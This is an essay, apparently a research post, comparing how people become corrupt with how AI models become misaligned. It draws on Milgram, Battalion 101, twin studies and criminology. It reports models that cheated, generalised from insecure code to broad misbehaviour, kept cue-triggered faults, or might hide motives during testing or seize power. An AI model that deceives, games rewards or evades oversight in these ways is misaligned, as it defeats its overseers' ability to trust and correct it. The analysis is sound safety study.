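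Gradual corruption is less common than people tend to think. Milgram's participants increased the shocks one switch at a time, and violent groups draw in recruits through small errands. But most of the policemen began with a massacre, and German children were taught Nazi ideas from their first years at school. Small steps may trap people because they have to justify each one before taking the next. Training also changes a model's weights in tiny steps, but the model doesn't have to justify them.

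In several cases a role made the bad act seem fitting. Milgram's participants were helping a scientist, and the policemen were serving in a war. The model trained on insecure code seemed to take on the character of someone who would write such code, and telling another model that cheating was allowed changed what its cheating implied about its character. A role matters less for Twitter users, who can learn to post angrier messages without seeing themselves differently.

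Dissent was missing or weak in most of the human cases. Secret groups cut their members off from critics, and few German parents resisted what their children learned at school. The nearest equivalent in AI is a training set in which every example encourages the same behaviour. But adding dissent does not reliably solve the problem. At Józefów, the rest of the men did not follow the few who stepped out, and some models trained on a mix of good and bad examples still misbehaved when given a cue.

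Researchers studied most of these cases because something had gone wrong, which makes the shared conditions look more powerful than they are. Ordinary activities such as choirs and apprenticeships also depend on approval and small steps. Better evidence comes from experiments that changed one condition and kept the rest the same. Milgram varied dissent, Brady and colleagues varied approval, and Betley and colleagues varied the apparent purpose of the code. The best experiments on small steps involve much milder acts, such as putting up a road-safety sign.

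### Where human decency comes from

Pope and Belrose give parents and teachers much of the credit for most people turning out decent. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes argues that they have mixed up two accounts. In one, adults mould children into kind people with rewards, punishments and a controlled environment. In the other, evolution gave children drives that make them want to fit in, help others and copy people they admire. Byrnes favours the second. He finds it almost as absurd to credit parents for adults being kind as for adults having four-chambered hearts, though he grants that parents can ruin a child through malnutrition, isolation or lead poisoning.

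If Byrnes is right, ordinary upbringing shows only that crude training methods work on a learner who already has suitable drives. He guesses that the drives behind compassion would take only hundreds of lines of code to describe, but nobody knows what those lines are.

Human ratings do not fill the gap, because they capture what adults prefer, not the drives those preferences grew from. Byrnes gives the example of laughter. He thinks the innate drive behind it involves hormone levels and signals deep in the brain, whereas a rater who marks a joke as funny is using an adult sense of humour.

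In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes describes the drive he considers most important, which he calls Approval Reward. When two people are paying attention to each other, one person's pleasure feels good to the other and their displeasure feels bad. The brain then produces the same signals when someone only imagines an absent person's reaction, so people take pride in following a rule even when nobody will know. Byrnes thinks that if a robot's owner secretly pressed a reward button on seeing it follow a rule, the robot would instead come to want its owner to notice it following rules.

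The same drive could explain much of what went wrong in the human cases. The policemen at Józefów cared what their comrades thought of them, and Twitter users post what their followers like. Byrnes writes that the desires people endorse are roughly those that would impress their friends and idols, and that nothing in this drive particularly prevents their values from changing. Someone who joins a cruel group could therefore come to endorse cruelty without feeling any loss.

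An AI that simply wanted a certain outcome would have a reason to keep that goal from changing, because it would be less likely to get the outcome if it later wanted something else. By this reasoning, an AI without Approval Reward might be harder to corrupt than a person, but it would also be harder to correct.

Byrnes accepts that today's language models show some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces, because they learned from people who have it. He takes no side on whether this will last as language models become more powerful. He worries about a different kind of AI, which would learn mainly by reinforcement and would lack Approval Reward unless programmers built it in.

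Belrose's reply does not depend on where human decency comes from. Developers can calculate how to change a network's connections to produce a desired behaviour, so in her view they can do directly what innate drives do indirectly in a child. She thinks this applies to a very wide range of AI systems, including ones that keep learning after release. Developers could test such a system by letting it learn for a while in different environments. She adds that if continued learning made the system unstable, its abilities should suffer along with its alignment.

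Developers can change a model's weights directly, which gives them a means of shaping its values, but they also need to know what to aim for. The insecure-code model became misaligned through the same kind of weight changes that developers use to make a model helpful.

Byrnes and Belrose also disagree about hidden motives. Pope and Belrose argued that training would dismantle any circuitry a model used for secret plans. Byrnes objects that a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it. Belrose asks why anyone would expect the brain's reward system to erase every such desire. Experiments with models partly support her. Training GPT-4o on good conversations removed nearly all the misalignment it had learned from insecure code, but a little still appeared when a cue was present. A habit that depends on a cue is much simpler than a secret plan, so the result is weak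 evidence about whether training would remove a secret plan.

### What twins show about values

Twin studies give a partial test of how much parents shape values. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins have equally similar surroundings, then

genetic share = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

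As an invented example, suppose that kindness scores correlate at 0.45 in identical twins and 0.25 in fraternal twins. Genes would account for 2 × (0.45 − 0.25), or 40%, of the differences between people. The home environment that twins share would account for another 5%, which is the rest of the identical twins' correlation. The remaining 55% would come from whatever makes identical twins differ, such as separate friends, chance events and measurement error.

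This genetic share is called heritability. According to *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics*, a 2015 analysis of all published twin studies put it at about 50% on average for behavioural traits. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviewed every published twin study of values and found statistically significant estimates ranging from 24.5% to 85.7%. The effects of a shared family environment were generally weaker.

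*Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations* (Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath, 2016) added parents to the comparison. The researchers asked 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11, and their parents, how much they each resembled imaginary people, such as one who wants to help others and one who wants to be in charge. Children's values resembled their parents' mainly because of shared genes, and the researchers found no evidence that parents influenced their children's values in other ways.

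The largest source of differences was experience that family members did not share. This category includes measurement error, and the questionnaire's reliability suggests that error made up over a quarter of the variation in the children's scores.

Such studies can also attribute the effects of culture to genes. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* explains that if culture passes from parent to child in the same proportions as genes do, researchers can tell the two apart only by studying families separated by adoption or fostering.

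Heritability measures how much of the difference between people is due to genetic differences, so a drive that everyone has equally adds nothing to it. Even a perfect estimate of heritability would therefore not show how much of human decency is innate. The twin studies count against the idea that parents shape their children's values, but they don't show where shared decency comes from.

Kandler and colleagues found that both parents and children rated power lowest of the eight values, which fits Byrnes's account. The children rated benevolence at about 4.8 out of 6 and power at 2.4. But these are stated attitudes, and nine-year-olds may have rated benevolence higher because they knew it sounded nicer.

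The twin studies are also consistent with the evidence on Nazi schooling. Twins are the same age and usually go through the same school system, so an influence on a whole generation doesn't appear as a difference between families. A twin study of German children in 1938 might have found that upbringing had little effect on their view of Jews, even if school had changed every child's view. A developer's control over a model's training data is closer to a government's control of schools than to a parent's influence at home.

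### Imitation in people and models

People and models also imitate in different ways. A child who hears a new word has to work out how to move her tongue and lips to say it, because her brain uses different signals for hearing and speaking. Byrnes concludes that people imitate others because past rewards have made them want to. A pretrained model's prediction of the next word is also its output, so it continues a racist rant without needing any desire to sound racist.

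Unlike a policeman who could watch his comrades shoot and decide not to join them, a model in pretraining cannot decide to ignore a page of text. Even so, a bad example may only add another character to those the model can play, because pretraining teaches it to imitate all kinds of people. This would explain why Tice and colleagues found that documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate of harmful choices only slightly, and not at all on questions the documents did not cover.

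Byrnes thinks imitation also keeps today's models from being ruthless. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he contrasts two ways an AI could learn to do difficult things. It could copy people who can do them, which would also pass on some human scruples, or it could search for whatever actions achieve a result. Under the second kind of training, trying to teach an AI not to lie tends to teach it not to get caught. Byrnes expects developers to turn to this kind of training to go far beyond what people already know.

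The experimental Claude model that learned to cheat behaved somewhat as Byrnes predicts. It refused the hackers' offer of freedom, but its reasoning mentioned the risk of getting caught. Yet other models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning showed almost no other misbehaviour. A reader commenting on Byrnes's essay gave the optimists' likely reply, that a model trained to imitate humans might keep human-like goals even as reinforcement learning made it more focused on results. The experiments so far fit both views because they all started with models already trained on human text.

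### Whether wrongdoing spreads in people

A model trained on insecure code may suggest hiring a hitman. The human equivalent would be a programmer who spends a month sabotaging customers' software and then starts praising dictators. Nobody has run that experiment, but criminologists have studied the related question of whether offenders keep to one kind of crime.

Heiler, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *A large-scale empirical investigation of specialization in criminal career*, analysed police charges against more than 580,000 people in a small central European country over about six years. Legal categories are a poor guide to which crimes go together, so the researchers grouped crimes that the same people committed more often than chance would predict. There were 21 groups, such as violent crime, drug crime and corruption. Of the 64,000 people with at least five charges, 83% had charges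 in more than one group.

This test of specialisation is strict, and becomes stricter as the number of charges rises. If a burglar commits 75% of his crimes in one group, the chance that all his charges fall in that group is 0.75⁵, or about 24%, for five charges and 0.75¹², or about 3%, for twelve. A man with a clear preference will therefore usually count as a generalist. Statistics Canada's *Specialization and versatility in offending* reports that over 90% of criminal careers with 12 or more incidents were varied, and attributes such differences largely to the number of incidents.

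Heiler and colleagues measured specialisation in each group of crimes by comparing how often a person committed two crimes in a row from that group with how often two unrelated people would. Multiplying the result by the group's share of all recorded crimes gives roughly the chance that a person's next crime was in the same group.

| Type of crime | Two in a row, compared with chance | Share of recorded crimes | Rough chance that the next crime was the same type |
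|---|---|---|---|
| Street crime, such as theft | 2.5 times | 27% | 66% |
| Economic crime, such as fraud | 5.4 times | 16% | 86% |
| Violent crime | 5.7 times | 4.9% | 28% |
| Computer crime | 194 times | 0.15% | 28% |
| Corruption | 320 times | 0.24% | 78% |
| Terrorism | 355 times | 0.02% | 8% |

The figures for computer crime and terrorism are large mostly because these crimes are rare. The last column is approximate, because the shares include people charged only once and some consecutive charges came from a single incident. Still, it suggests that people who commit fraud or take bribes usually do the same thing again, while violent offenders usually do something else next.

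A 2013 review for the US Department of Justice (Piquero, Hawkins and colleagues, *Bulletin 2*) also concludes that frequent offenders commit many kinds of crime. Those who specialise tend to move within a broad category, for example from theft to burglary to selling stolen goods. In a study that followed South London men to age 40, the total number of convictions was the best predictor of a conviction for violence.

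These results give some support to the persona account of emergent misalignment, which rests on the assumption that broadly bad characters are more common in human writing than narrowly bad ones. Among the frequent offenders Heiler and colleagues studied, generalists outnumbered specialists by about five to one.

A man who steals, fights and sells drugs may have been reckless before he did any of these things, so his varied criminal record does not show that one crime led to another. Piquero and colleagues find strong evidence for such lasting differences between people, and some evidence that crime leads to more crime by weakening a person's ties to others. The cause is much clearer in the insecure-code experiment, because the researchers compared models that differed only in their training.

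People who first break the law as adults are a closer comparison, because they have had time to become law-abiding, much as a model usually learns to be helpful before harmful fine-tuning. Some of their crimes, such as tax evasion and corporate fraud, depend on opportunities that teenagers rarely have. *Criminal Trajectories of White-collar Offenders* traced 644 people whom Dutch authorities had prosecuted for white-collar crime, and 78% belonged to groups that had started as adults and offended rarely. In an American sample in *White collar crime and criminal careers*, 48.3% were repeat offenders, and one-time offenders tended to be older when they offended. Many of these people apparently did not go on to a life of crime.

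Less reassuringly, a study co-written by the criminologist Arjan Blokland found that most people convicted of fraud also had significant records for other serious crimes, although they did specialise in fraud. The samples may differ, since fraud includes far more than office crime.

Narrow wrongdoing in people may also reflect a lack of opportunity. An official can take bribes only for something he controls, and an accountant who falsifies the books may never have a chance to betray his country. A chatbot can give harmful advice about marriage as easily as it can write bad code. Police records also miss much of what the misalignment tests measure, because acts such as giving a friend cruel advice are not crimes. Even so, nothing in the research on people resembles a model's shift from writing faulty code to saying it wants to enslave humanity.

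### Advantages of models and people

Developers' main advantages are control over a model's data, repeatable tests and saved copies, but these help only if developers know what to look for. OpenAI had no test for flattery before it released the sycophantic GPT-4o, and the model trained on poisonous fish recipes seemed normal until a user mentioned a fishing trip.

The advantages would also shrink if future AI systems kept learning as people do. Byrnes points out that a person can work out something important about string theory just by lying in bed and thinking. If an AI could learn from its own thoughts, choosing what it read would give developers less control over it. Testing it would also be harder, because each test could change it. Belrose's proposal to include continued learning in the tests would help, but no test can cover everything a system might learn over ten years.

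People have some protection that nobody designed, because they have ties outside the group that is pressuring them. Most converts to the Unification Church had homes to return to, and many delinquent teenagers later found jobs and married, which left them less opportunity for crime. Lieutenant Buchmann, who refused to take part in the massacre at Józefów, had a business in Hamburg and knew many Jews through his work. A model's only equivalent is a saved copy, which has no effect until a developer restores it.

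People also have limited power, so without others' help, someone who becomes cruel can usually harm only those within reach. Carlsmith suggests that an AI that behaves well could stop doing so when it gains more opportunity to seize power, much as power corrupts people. Most of the reassuring evidence about human decency comes from people who never had that opportunity.

### Ten guards or ten copies

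Independent judgement can protect a group even when its members are not especially reliable. Suppose ten guards control a power station, sabotage requires all ten to cooperate, and each guard has a 5% chance of being corrupt. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten are corrupt is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If the guards are instead ten copies of one model, and the 5% is the chance that its training went wrong, then either all of them are corrupt or none are, so the probability that all ten are corrupt is 5%.

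| | Ten independent people | Ten copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| None corrupt | 60% | 95% |
| At least one corrupt | 40% | 5% |
| At least six corrupt | 1 in 360,000 | 5% |
| All ten corrupt | 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

Copies of one model are safer guards than independent people when a single bad guard could cause a disaster, for example by leaking a password. When a disaster would take several guards acting together, independent people are far safer.

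Real people are rarely independent, though. Let *c* be the chance that a shared influence, such as a commander or a fear of looking weak, makes all ten guards go the same way. Each guard's own risk is still 5%, but the probability that all ten are corrupt becomes

*c* × 0.05 + (1 − *c*) × 0.05¹⁰

If *c* is only 10%, the result is about 1 in 200, 50 billion times the result for fully independent guards. In Battalion 101 *c* would have been much higher, since the men lived together in a foreign country and worried about what the others thought of them. Human groups therefore get much of their safety from members who don't all answer to the same people.

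Copies of a model can also behave differently from one another. If the fault appears only after an unusual cue, ten copies working on different tasks may not all encounter that cue. Carlsmith relies on something like this when he suggests that, if a few copies went wrong on strange inputs, the vast majority of the others could help deal with them. This would not work if training had given every copy a fault that appeared in ordinary work, or if an attacker could send the same cue to all of them. Guards based on different companies' models would be less alike, but those models are trained on much of the same text.

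### How human-like safe motives must be

The differences between people and models would matter less if a safe AI did not have to think like a person. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his essay, argues that it may not have to. He was responding to Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect training to produce a tangle of alien drives. They argue that a superintelligent AI with such drives would take over the world and turn it into something worthless to people.

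Carlsmith thinks developers should build AI that follows instructions and refuses to lie, escape or resist being shut down. Such an AI has to recognise forbidden actions and reject them, which leaves more room for error than reshaping the world to suit its own long-term goals. He accepts that an AI which did reshape the world would need almost exactly the right goals, because extreme pursuit of a slightly wrong one could ruin everything else. Similarly, a program with a slightly odd concept of a cat can still identify cats in unfamiliar photographs, but the oddities would matter much more if it had to produce the most catlike image possible.

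He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty in every training example but differs in some other cases. The second AI is not necessarily dangerous. Two people can disagree about whether a far-fetched statement is a lie and still both be trustworthy in ordinary life and in many unusual situations. To be safe, schmonesty only has to rule out the dangerous lies the AI will have a chance to tell.

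Carlsmith acknowledges several ways in which this could fail:

- An AI that refuses to lie may find a way to seize power without lying.
- Its refusal may carry too little weight when a lie would be very useful. If the refusal carried unlimited weight, the AI might become so anxious about lying that it was no longer useful.
- Strange motives are harder to predict in new situations, and an AI could hide them during testing.

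He expects the approach to work best for AI of intermediate ability, which developers can still supervise and restrict. He calls relying on alien motives "extremely scary" and hopes that such AI will help researchers find a better method before anyone builds superintelligence.

Carlsmith notes that misbehaving models have so far mostly pursued goals that people can recognise, such as finishing a task or avoiding being shut down. This fits the comparison with a human lifetime better than the comparison with evolution, which predicts much stranger goals. But the human cases also show that recognisable motives can be dangerous. The teachers in Milgram's experiments had an ordinary aversion to hurting people, but in many of them it was too weak to make them stop.
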